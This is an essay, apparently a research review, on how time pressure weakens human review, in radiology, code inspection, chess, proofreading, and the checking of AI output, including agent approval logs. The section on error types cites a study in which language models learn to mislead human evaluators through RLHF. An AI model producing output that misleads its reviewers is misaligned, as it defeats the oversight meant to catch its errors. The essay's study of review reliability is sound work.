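A radiologist reading a scan also searches for a problem that may not be there. In a 2015 pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each read 12 scans at their normal pace, which the researchers had measured beforehand, and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast.

At normal speed, the radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%). At double speed they made 16 in 60 (27%), and four of the five radiologists did worse. The researchers set the pace and balanced the difficulty of the scans, so radiologists spending longer on hard cases can't explain the result.

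But the study was very small. With 60 reports at each speed, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and even that range is calculated as if the reports were independent, though they came from only five radiologists. Over months at the faster pace, the radiologists might have adapted, or they might have become tired and done worse. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases and longer periods of fast reading.

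An earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues gave a milder result. Fourteen radiologists reported on 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. Nearly all coped with half their usual time, though they said they couldn't have kept it up. They also raised fewer false alarms under pressure. This may not be an improvement, because people who report fewer abnormalities of any kind will raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real abnormalities. The major misses that Sokolovskaya and colleagues counted could come from this kind of leniency or from a loss of accuracy.

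Other researchers started with scans that had discrepancies in their reports and compared their reporting times with those of control scans. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, the 27 CT scans with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 for the controls. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

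This doesn't show that hurrying is harmless. CT reporting times varied so much that a sample of 27 could miss a difference of several minutes. Difficult scans also probably take longer and lead to more mistakes, which could offset any tendency for rushed reports to contain more errors. Lazic, who presented the results, said the samples were still larger than any previously published.

Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin found many articles on the subject rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. They accept that this can be appropriate for a pilot study but object to applying the results to all radiologists. Sokolovskaya and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that doubling reading speed can cause more misses, but it can't reliably establish how many more.

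### How fast can a programmer inspect code?

Software engineers have had recommended speeds for reading code for decades. In a formal inspection, several people each read the code on their own, then go through it together. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, summarises the rules that Fagan set out in 1976 and 1986. Inspectors should prepare at about 100 lines an hour, and no more than 200. The meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour, and no more than 250, and should last two hours at most.

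Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested the limit of 200 lines an hour on two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programs came from a course called the Personal Software Process, in which programmers record every defect they find and how long they spend on each step. Reviews at or below the limit found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Review speed still mattered after adjustment for the programmer's ability. These rates count only defects that someone eventually found, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

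In Paulk's earlier analysis of data from the course, each extra hour of design review per 1,000 lines went with a detection rate about two percentage points higher. Slowing from 400 lines an hour to 200 adds 2.5 hours per 1,000 lines, which corresponds to about five points. Slowing again to 100 adds another five hours, which corresponds to about ten more points.

Review speed, program size, design time and the programmer's ability together explained only 2–5% of the variation in detection rates for design reviews. Much of the rest may be noise, because a small program has few defects and a review often catches all of them or none. Review speed can still have a real effect on average, as the clock does in chess.

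The programmers were also checking their own work at a pace they chose. Careful people may read more slowly and also find more defects, so some of the five points may reflect carefulness rather than time. Paulk measured ability by how many defects were left for testing to find in each programmer's first three programs, which may only partly capture carefulness. Most of the programmers also read faster than the recommended limit, so the evidence for that limit comes from a minority of the reviews.

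NASA's records give even less support for a fixed speed. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data on 2,529 inspections of code, designs and other material. They compared inspections that kept to NASA's recommended number of pages per hour with those that didn't:

| Period | Average defects found at the recommended speed | Average defects found at other speeds |
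|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 | 4.1 |

The later difference could easily be due to chance, and only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended speed. The earlier result isn't strong evidence either. NASA based its recommendation on inspections from the early 1990s, so the older data may partly overlap with the evidence behind it. The comparison also counts the defects inspectors found without showing how many they missed. A document full of defects takes longer to discuss, which could make slow inspections look more effective than they are. This is the opposite of the selection effect in chess, which makes slow decisions look worse.

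Following the recommendations would also take a lot of time. CM Crossroads describes 2,500 code reviews at Cisco that covered 3.2 million lines, or 1,280 lines per review on average. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than six hours for an average review.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI puts reviewers under time pressure mainly by giving them more to review. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes made by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

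Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes, and the additional changes tended to be larger. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than human reviewers. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. But developers didn't revert or fix a larger share of changes afterwards.

The silent approvals look like leniency, and the flat repair rate may mean that it did little harm. The rate could also have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught errors that people no longer looked for, or because the AI-written code contained fewer errors. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed, since developers repair a change only after someone finds a problem. He and colleagues measured how many changes people reviewed, not how many minutes they spent on each, so their figures can't show how the detection rate depends on time.

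Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Some reviewers may check AI code just as carefully but see less point in writing comments on it. The rankings show only relative priorities, so they can't show whether total review time rose or fell.

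Open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, show similar signs of light review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted changes from AI agents faster on average than changes from people, though changes from four of the five agents attracted more comments. Both papers suggest that people may give AI the easier tasks, so faster or lighter review isn't necessarily careless.

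### Why hurried reviewers accept more

The patent, radiology and software studies all allow a rough estimate of what happens when review time halves. The software row uses Paulk's figures for design reviews.

| Reviewers | Effect of half the time | Main change | Could a selection effect explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Frakes and Wasserman) | 10–19 points more applications granted | Leniency, probably with some loss of accuracy | Unlikely, though looser supervision might contribute |
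| Radiologists (Sokolovskaya and colleagues) | Major misses up from 10% to 27% | More misses, with unknown leniency | Unlikely, but the sample was tiny |
| Programmers (Paulk) | About 5 points fewer defects found | More misses, with unknown leniency | Yes, because they chose their own pace |

These effects can't be ranked by size, because a missed defect is always an error but a granted application may well deserve its patent. The patent study is the strongest evidence that having less time changes decisions, because its sample was huge and the time cuts were unrelated to the individual application. The radiology experiment controlled time more directly but had too few readers to give a reliable figure.

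*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about limiting how much AI output reaches reviewers, generalises from the patent study that review becomes more lenient and less reliable when people have less time per item. The loss of reliability fits most of the laboratory and chess evidence. Whether reviewers become more lenient probably depends on how much work it takes to reject something. Patent examiners have to find evidence and write an argument to refuse a patent, but can grant one with almost no explanation. Similarly, programmers reviewing code usually have to explain an objection, but can approve a change without comment.

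In Sultan and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, by contrast, people could call a headline false as easily as true. A six-second limit made them less accurate without shifting their response bias. At Cigna, the software had already flagged the claim, and the doctors could deny it in about a second. Less time may therefore push people towards whichever answer takes the least work, which for AI output is usually to accept it.

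If reviewers are lenient because they have no time to look for evidence, asking them to reject more is unlikely to fix the problem. A patent examiner who has skipped the search doesn't know which applications to reject.

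## What happens when people check AI output against a time limit?

Workplace records rarely show which items were wrong, but experimenters who choose when an AI errs can count how often people accept its mistakes. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) took this approach, using a simulated AI and an invented medical task. Like most of the experiments below, it used short tasks and an AI far simpler than current systems, so its results are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how often they catch errors by today's models.

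Online participants treated a series of sick aliens. For each one, they applied a page of rules to a list of symptoms to find the best of five medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason for each choice. Overreliance was the share of the AI's weaker or wrong recommendations that participants also gave as their answer.

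In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some had no timer, and others had a 60-second countdown for each alien, which turned red at zero, though they could still answer after that. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. Accuracy in the table includes half credit for the weaker medicine.

| | Time per alien, without and with timer | Accuracy, without and with timer | Overreliance, without and with timer |
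|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s → 44 s | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI's answer first | 76 s → 41 s | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s → 55 s | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's answer came first, the timer cut the time people spent on each alien by almost half, and they accepted many more flawed recommendations. If every flawed recommendation counts as an error to catch, people caught 59% of errors without the timer and 41% with it. The true drop could plausibly be from 7 to 29 percentage points. Overreliance rose less among people who answered before seeing the AI's answer.

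Accuracy barely changed, because the AI was usually right and copying its answer was quick. A manager who tracked only accuracy would have seen a three-point drop and missed the much larger drop in detection. The detection figures are rough, because participants who arrived at the weaker medicine on their own also count as having relied on the AI.

Swaroop and colleagues had first tried a different design in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the AI's answer was shown first, overreliance rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer, a difference that could be chance. People who had worked against the timer seem to have kept working quickly after it was removed, so the blocks without a timer weren't a fair comparison. If reviewers do the same, a rushed week could affect their work in the quieter week that follows.

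People also differed a lot in how much they relied on the AI. Those who relied on it heavily in the first ten minutes of the main experiment tended to do so in the last ten. The half who relied on it least scored higher than the AI alone, even with the timer, but the other half didn't.

### Less time to look or less time to reconsider

Time pressure sometimes makes people less likely to follow the AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and separately varied how long they could study the problem and how long they then had to make a final decision. People with less time for the final decision were less likely to follow the AI, and participants generally stuck to their first answers. The effect of cutting the time to study the problem depended on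 the task.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only the viewing time in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again with no time limit but without seeing the faces again.

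| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often when they had less time to look, which is the increased reliance in the title. But their first answers were also worse, so they disagreed with the system more often. Judging by the published figures, they deferred to the system in about half of these disagreements at every viewing time. Time pressure therefore led to more disagreements, but it did not clearly make people more likely to defer in each one.

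Participants were also poor at choosing when to defer to the system. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence in their first answer mattered more than whether the system was right. When they had called that answer a guess, they changed it to match the system's on about 30% of trials, compared with 7% when they had said "definitely".

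Hua and colleagues had expected people to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure. On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10, relative to accuracy before the advice. The difference could be due to chance, because each person saw only two system errors at each viewing time. Two errors in 26 pairs is realistic for a good system, but it makes changes in detection hard to measure.

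Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct estimate they had made on their own.

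Under time pressure, experts didn't abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The two weights were nearly equal, and the AI's rose when time was short. The rate of switching doesn't capture this change, because an expert can move further towards a wrong number without going from right to wrong.

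These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who are short of time tend to keep the answer they already have. They keep the AI's answer if it is on the screen from the start, or their own if they have already formed one and have little time to reconsider. People who had too little time to form a good answer have more reason to switch. Most reviewers of AI output see the AI's answer first, so they are most like the participants whose overreliance rose from 41% to 59%.

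*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) found that the order of advice and inspection also mattered when people screened X-rays of luggage. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image and worked either alone or with an automated aid. The shorter limit worsened decisions for people working alone and for those who saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image themselves. It did not worsen decisions when the advice came after their own inspection.

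### When is it better to rely on the AI?

Relying on the AI more is a mistake only if the person could have done better by relying on it less. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone in the available time is right with probability h. If their errors are unrelated, then when they disagree,

chance that the AI is right = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)).

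When faces were shown for 2 seconds, the system was right 92.3% of the time and people were right 62.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the system would be right in 88% of disagreements, and in 85% when people had 10 seconds. In a disagreement, the system is more likely to be right whenever its accuracy is higher than the person's, and even the first answers that people called "definitely" correct were right only 74% of the time. People were right less than half the time on the pairs that the system got wrong, so overriding it was even less likely to be correct than these estimates suggest.

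Participants would therefore have scored higher by accepting every verdict, but they would then have caught none of the system's errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. When the system is right 88% of the time, overriding it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict is at least seven times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A border agency might well think that letting in an impostor is far worse than making seven unnecessary passport checks. A newspaper checking search terms probably wouldn't see such a large difference between the two kinds of mistake.

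In the alien experiment, by contrast, the AI alone scored 70%, people alone with the timer scored 51%, and people with the timer who saw the AI's answer first scored 74%. People who could rarely solve the puzzle in 40 seconds could still sometimes see that the AI's reason didn't fit the rules. In the face experiment, the system gave a verdict with nothing to check, and the faces were no longer visible. People under time pressure can improve on the results of a more accurate AI if checking its answer takes less time than producing one.

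Researchers disagree about whether time pressure can help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The later study suggests that this benefit appears only when the target is hard to find. This makes sense because people who can easily find the target themselves gain little from deferring to the aid.

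Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either of their luggage experiments, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, uncovering parts of it with the mouse. Time pressure made them worse at telling whether a target was present when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when hurried, and also when they had the aid. Their performance with the aid held up under time pressure because the aid was good, but they still did worse than the aid alone.

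When an aid is reliable, it can be hard to notice that people have largely stopped checking it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, compared with working without the assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Another experiment added time pressure. An accurate assistant made up for some of the harm this caused, but a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without the time pressure.

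### Ten minutes or thirty with a language model

All of these tasks take about a minute at most. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task closer to office work. In it, 393 people acted as city councillors and decided whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. In a pilot with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes.

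Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model, for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. Others had no chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how much to trust them, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Score after 10 minutes | Score after 30 minutes | Gain |
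|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Zhi and colleagues conclude that having the chatbot from the start helps people who are short of time and harms those who have plenty. The average scores fit this, but the evidence for each claim is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start clearly outscored only those who got it at the end, with little more than three minutes to use it. They didn't clearly outscore people who had no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no difference in essay scores between groups was large enough to rule out chance.

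The better-supported finding is that extra time helped much more when people started without the chatbot. Another 20 minutes raised their scores by three or four points, compared with about one point for people who started with it. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout could recall the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who never had it. The chatbot users also judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly less often, 34% of the time compared with 44%. The two groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so the chatbot users probably didn't notice they were doing worse.

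The experiment can't show how often reviewers catch AI errors, because participants were writing rather than reviewing and the researchers' own tests found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document. But a reviewer needs to know the sources to notice that a summary contradicts them. If people who start from an AI's account don't use extra time to read the sources, reviewers given more time may catch fewer errors than the added time would suggest.

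### A hackathon and a research sprint

Experimenters usually decide what people have to check, but people at work can also change how much they ask the AI to produce. For *Quick Build, Careful Check*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four participants from different teams at a 28-hour hackathon, where teams race to build software. One student normally asked AI for code in small pieces and worked through each before using it. During the event, the student "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code" and later worried that they couldn't explain all of it.

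Zhou and colleagues write that "participants" gave up working in small, reviewable pieces, but only one, a student, describes doing so. All four participants said they wanted to check AI output, and one said the code still needed checking line by line. Another, a software engineer new to data science, often couldn't tell whether the output was right. More time might not have helped much without more knowledge of the subject.

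*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a sprint in which twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, using any of several AI tools. All three teams reported that the AI produced material faster than they could take it in, and two said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team stopped using AI for experiment design, where mistakes would have been hardest to undo.

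Silent observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. Some of those 27 may still have been checked, since observers could log only decisions that the team made openly and may have been too busy to record everything. No team in the sprint worked without AI or with more time, so the effect of AI can't be separated from that of the tight deadline.

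Interviews and observations like these can show why people stop checking, including causes an experiment would miss, but not how common the behaviour is or how many errors escape because of it. People may also remember checking more carefully than they did, especially when they think checking is expected of them. Still, the student's account points to a gap in the experiments. If hurried people accept larger pieces of AI output as well as spending less time on each line, experiments that keep the item the same will understate how much review suffers.

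### What an approval rate can show

Some coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands, ask the user to approve an action before they take it. A log of these requests shows how often users say yes and how quickly. An approval rate close to 100% may look like proof that nobody is paying attention, but it depends mainly on how many of the proposed actions are harmful. In this invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful:

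| User | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Misses half the harmful actions | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 20 harmless actions by mistake | 0 | 20 | 98% |

The first and last users have the same approval rate, although one stops every harmful action and the other stops none. The user who approves everything has an approval rate only two percentage points higher than the perfect user's. A low approval rate doesn't prove careful review either, because users may refuse harmless actions when they change their minds about what they want.

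Approval times are more informative, but mostly when they are very short. Someone who approves a 60-word request in two seconds can't have read all of it, though that may be fine if they have just asked for exactly that action and recognise it. A long approval time is even less informative, because the user may have been doing something else.

Testing whether users are really reviewing actions requires knowing which actions were harmful and comparing how often users approved harmful and harmless ones. If the two rates are equal, the users' approval adds no protection, whatever the overall approval rate.

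## Which errors get past a hurried reviewer?

Two reviewers can each catch 70% of errors but miss very different ones, as one might miss misspelt names and the other false figures. A reviewer can spot some errors just by reading the line, while others take a comparison, a lookup or several steps of reasoning to find, and omissions leave nothing on the page to see.

AI systems make all five kinds of error. The code and argument examples below come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), and the heart-valve example comes from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists patients' stresses among the details that AI note-takers most often leave out.

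| What it takes to see the error | AI-written example |
|---|---|
| Reading the line | Code that looks for an item outside the bounds of a list, which can crash the program |
| Comparing two parts | An argument that starts by defending answer A and ends by defending answer B |
| Looking something up | A summary that calls a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the records call it "moderate" |
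| Several steps of reasoning | A claim that publishers who stop charging readers can spend the subscription money on research |
| Noticing what is missing | A note of a doctor's appointment that leaves out the stress the patient described |

Readers would no longer be paying for subscriptions, so the publishers would have no subscription money to spend. But the sentence reads smoothly, and a reviewer has to stop and connect its two halves to see the problem.

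How easy an error is to catch also depends on the reviewer. For example, a reporter checking a summary of their own story knows the right year without looking it up.

AI prose rarely contains the errors that are easiest to spot, such as typos and bad grammar. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people who are good at telling AI text from human text often mention the AI text's near-perfect grammar. Typos in a human draft can be a sign that the writer was careless, but the lack of typos in an AI draft is little evidence that its facts are right.

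### Spelling and meaning

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, asked 48 people to correct passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers" swapped. Bold italics marked the errors in half the passages.

| Kind of error | Corrected when unmarked | Corrected when marked |
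|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 76% | 92% |
| Grammar | 63% | 82% |
| Meaning | 39% | 76% |

People found errors of meaning harder to notice than to fix. They could correct about three-quarters of these errors when they knew where to look, but fewer than four in ten when they had to find the errors themselves.

These readers had plenty of time. They got seven minutes for each passage, which takes about a minute and a half to read once, and Shafto didn't vary the limit. They also knew they were looking for errors, and about one word in fifteen was wrong. Reviewers of good AI output see far fewer errors, so they may well catch less than 39% of errors of this kind.

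Some indirect evidence suggests that a shorter limit would widen the gap. Shafto's older participants corrected as many spelling errors as the younger ones but fewer errors of grammar and meaning. In earlier research that Shafto describes, background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context, but no worse at finding spelling errors. People seem to start missing errors of meaning first when their attention is stretched. Time pressure could have the same effect, although a hurried reader may be paying full attention.

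A study of ordinary reading did vary the time. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, 39 people had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text:

| | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Words read per minute | 191 | 166 |
| Words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of looking back at earlier text | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 59% | 83% |

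When given a third of the time, people read only about 15% faster. They coped mainly by reading less of the text and looking back less. A reader who doesn't look back will find it harder to notice that the fourth paragraph contradicts the first. But the experiment tested comprehension, so we can't tell from it how many contradictions people would have missed.

*One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018) compared regular reading with skimming and spell checking. Skimmers skipped more words than regular readers and understood less. Spell checkers also understood less, even though they skipped fewer words and took longer. A reviewer who spends a short review looking for typos may therefore be less likely to notice a false claim, and AI drafts contain few typos anyway.

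In a 1983 experiment by Levy, people with limited time caught more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. The follow-up study *Proofreading familiar text* removed a possible flaw in that experiment and found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar text.

### How deep is the error?

A chess engine can measure how subtle a mistake is. It scores every legal move by looking one half-move ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), then scores them all again looking two half-moves ahead, and so on. A bad move may score well for many rounds until the engine finds the reply that refutes it. The depth of the error is the number of half-moves ahead the engine had to look to find that reply.

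*Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) describes a capture by Vladimir Kramnik in the 2008 world championship match that seemed to win a pawn. The engine also ranked the capture first from depth 9 to depth 14. At depth 15 it found the reply that Viswanathan Anand played five moves later, after which Kramnik resigned. Regan and his student Tamal Biswas call 14 the "depth of satisficing", meaning the greatest depth at which the engine still ranked the mistaken move first. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough.

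In *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data*, Biswas and Regan (2016) used over a million moves from tournament games to calculate how deep a chess engine had to search before the mistakes of different groups of players looked wrong. The average mistake by a novice looked wrong almost as soon as the engine started searching. For the best players in the world, the depth was only slightly above 10. Biswas and Regan could therefore distinguish levels of skill from players' mistakes alone.

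Regan also compared moves 9 to 25 with moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time before the deadline at move 40. The mistakes in the later group were shallower. This would make sense if players miss very deep mistakes whether or not they are hurried, and time pressure mainly adds mistakes they would otherwise have caught. Likewise, the errors a reviewer misses only because of hurry may be less subtle, on average, than those the reviewer would have missed anyway. But Regan used move numbers instead of clock times, and later positions differ from earlier ones, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

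Biswas and Regan (2015), in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, provide a more direct comparison between fast and slow games. They measured how far a move's early scores differ from its final one, which they call swing:

swing = sum over depths d from 1 to 19 of (δ_d − δ_19).

Here δ_d is how far the move falls short of the best-looking move at depth d, after an adjustment that gives less weight to differences when one side is far ahead. The best move at depth 19 has a δ_19 of zero. If it looked one unit worse than the best-looking move for three rounds and then became the best-looking move itself, its swing would be 3. A high swing means that a good move looked bad for a long time.

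The slow games below gave players at least 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. The fast games come from the 2013 World Blitz Championship, where players had three minutes plus two seconds per move. The percentages, calculated from Biswas and Regan's counts, are how often players chose the engine's best move.

| Swing of the best move | Slow games, players rated about 2600 | Blitz games, average rating 2611 |
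|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 | 43% | 32% |
| 2 to 3 | 35% | 26% |
| 3 to 4 | 33% | 21% |
| 4 to 5 | 26% | 18% |

In both formats, players were much less likely to find the best move when its merit took longer to appear. Blitz lowered their success by a similar amount at every level, 8 to 11 percentage points. Overall, the blitz players did about as well as players rated 1800 to 2100 would in slow games.

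Whether hurry affects subtle cases more depends on the measure. Blitz players found 14% fewer of the best moves with the lowest swing than slow players did, and 30% fewer of those with the highest, so hurry seems to hurt more on subtle cases. But misses rose by 31% in the lowest group and only 11% in the highest, because slow players were already missing most of the high-swing moves. A manager who tracks detection rates could therefore conclude that hurry hurts most on subtle errors, while one who counts escaped errors could conclude the opposite about the same reviewers.

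The table is a limited guide to review, partly because it covers good moves that look bad, whereas a subtle error in an AI draft looks better than it is. Players who missed the best move may have chosen another good one. The fast and slow games also involved different positions and sometimes players of different strengths.

Biswas and Regan also found that when an engine scores two moves as exactly equal, players choose the one it lists first 58% of the time. They found that the first move listed tends to have the lower swing, so its merit is visible sooner. This supports the idea that people favour whatever looks good early.

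Depth best explains why reviewers miss errors of reasoning. Thinking harder doesn't help a reviewer catch a false date or an invented quotation without opening the source. But some false citations resemble Kramnik's capture. The cited paper exists, its authors and year are right, and it covers the right subject, but it reports the opposite result. Each check that the citation passes gives the reviewer another reason to stop before reading the results.

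### When a good enough answer stops the search

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied why people stop searching too soon. They tracked the eye movements of 17 expert and 17 novice players as they looked for the best move in four test positions. Each position seemed to contain a well-known checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece prevented it. The familiar move was still good in one position, though there was a better move elsewhere on the board, and it was a blunder in the other three.

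When the familiar move was good, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at the corner of the board where that move was, while the 9 experts who found a better move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked elsewhere.

Sheridan and Reingold's explanation is that players who see that the familiar move is a blunder start looking for another. A familiar move that improves the position gives them no such signal. In interviews afterwards, two of the experts and four of the novices who had chosen the familiar move still believed it led to checkmate. The rest thought, correctly, that it helped White.

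In earlier experiments by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, players kept looking at the squares involved in a familiar solution while reporting that they were searching for alternatives. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, similar players found the best move. The first group had been capable of finding it too, but the familiar solution prevented them. A reviewer could likewise sincerely report checking an answer for problems while mostly rereading the parts that support it.

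Mildly wrong AI answers may get past reviewers for the same reason. If a summary describes the wrong patient, the reviewer stops trusting it and goes back to the records. If it describes the right patient and lists the right drugs but calls a moderate condition severe, most checks succeed and nothing prompts another one. That error could still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, whereas the familiar chess move still helped White.

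The experiment supports this idea only indirectly, because the players thought of the familiar move themselves, whereas a reviewer receives the answer from an AI. Only one position had a good familiar move, so something else about that position might explain the result. Experts and novices had identical scores, but with only 17 players in each group, expertise could still make a difference.

In Sheridan and Reingold's study, time pressure didn't cause experts to miss the better move. Players had up to three minutes per position, and no expert used all of it. The study didn't test a shorter limit, but more experts might have missed the better move under one, because those who found it took time to turn away from the familiar move.

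Radiologists have a similar problem, called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality can keep them from finding others. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the two effects may have a common cause, though researchers still disagree about what causes the radiologists' misses. Correcting one obvious mistake could lead a reviewer of AI output to stop looking for others.

### Planted errors and missing information

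Records of real mistakes are a poor guide to what reviewers miss. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses newspaper corrections to classify factual errors that got into print. Corrections include only errors that someone later noticed, and they don't show how many similar errors editors caught before publication. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors themselves.

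Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

The reviewers were AI systems, so the result can't show what people would miss, but it does show that omissions can be hard to detect even for reviewers that read the whole paper and don't get tired. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have caught many errors by flagging almost everything.

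Differences between other kinds of error are less clear. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. It found 67% of the mistakes in formulas, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in text and 54% in cross-references. With so few mistakes of each kind, these differences could easily be due to chance.

In medicine, omissions also seem to be the most common serious weakness of AI summaries. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues that found omissions in 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries and invented information in only two. If reviewers caught half the inventions and a fifth of the omissions, they would pass one summary with an invention and 20 with omissions. Most of these might do little harm, since the study classed only one summary as moderately harmful.

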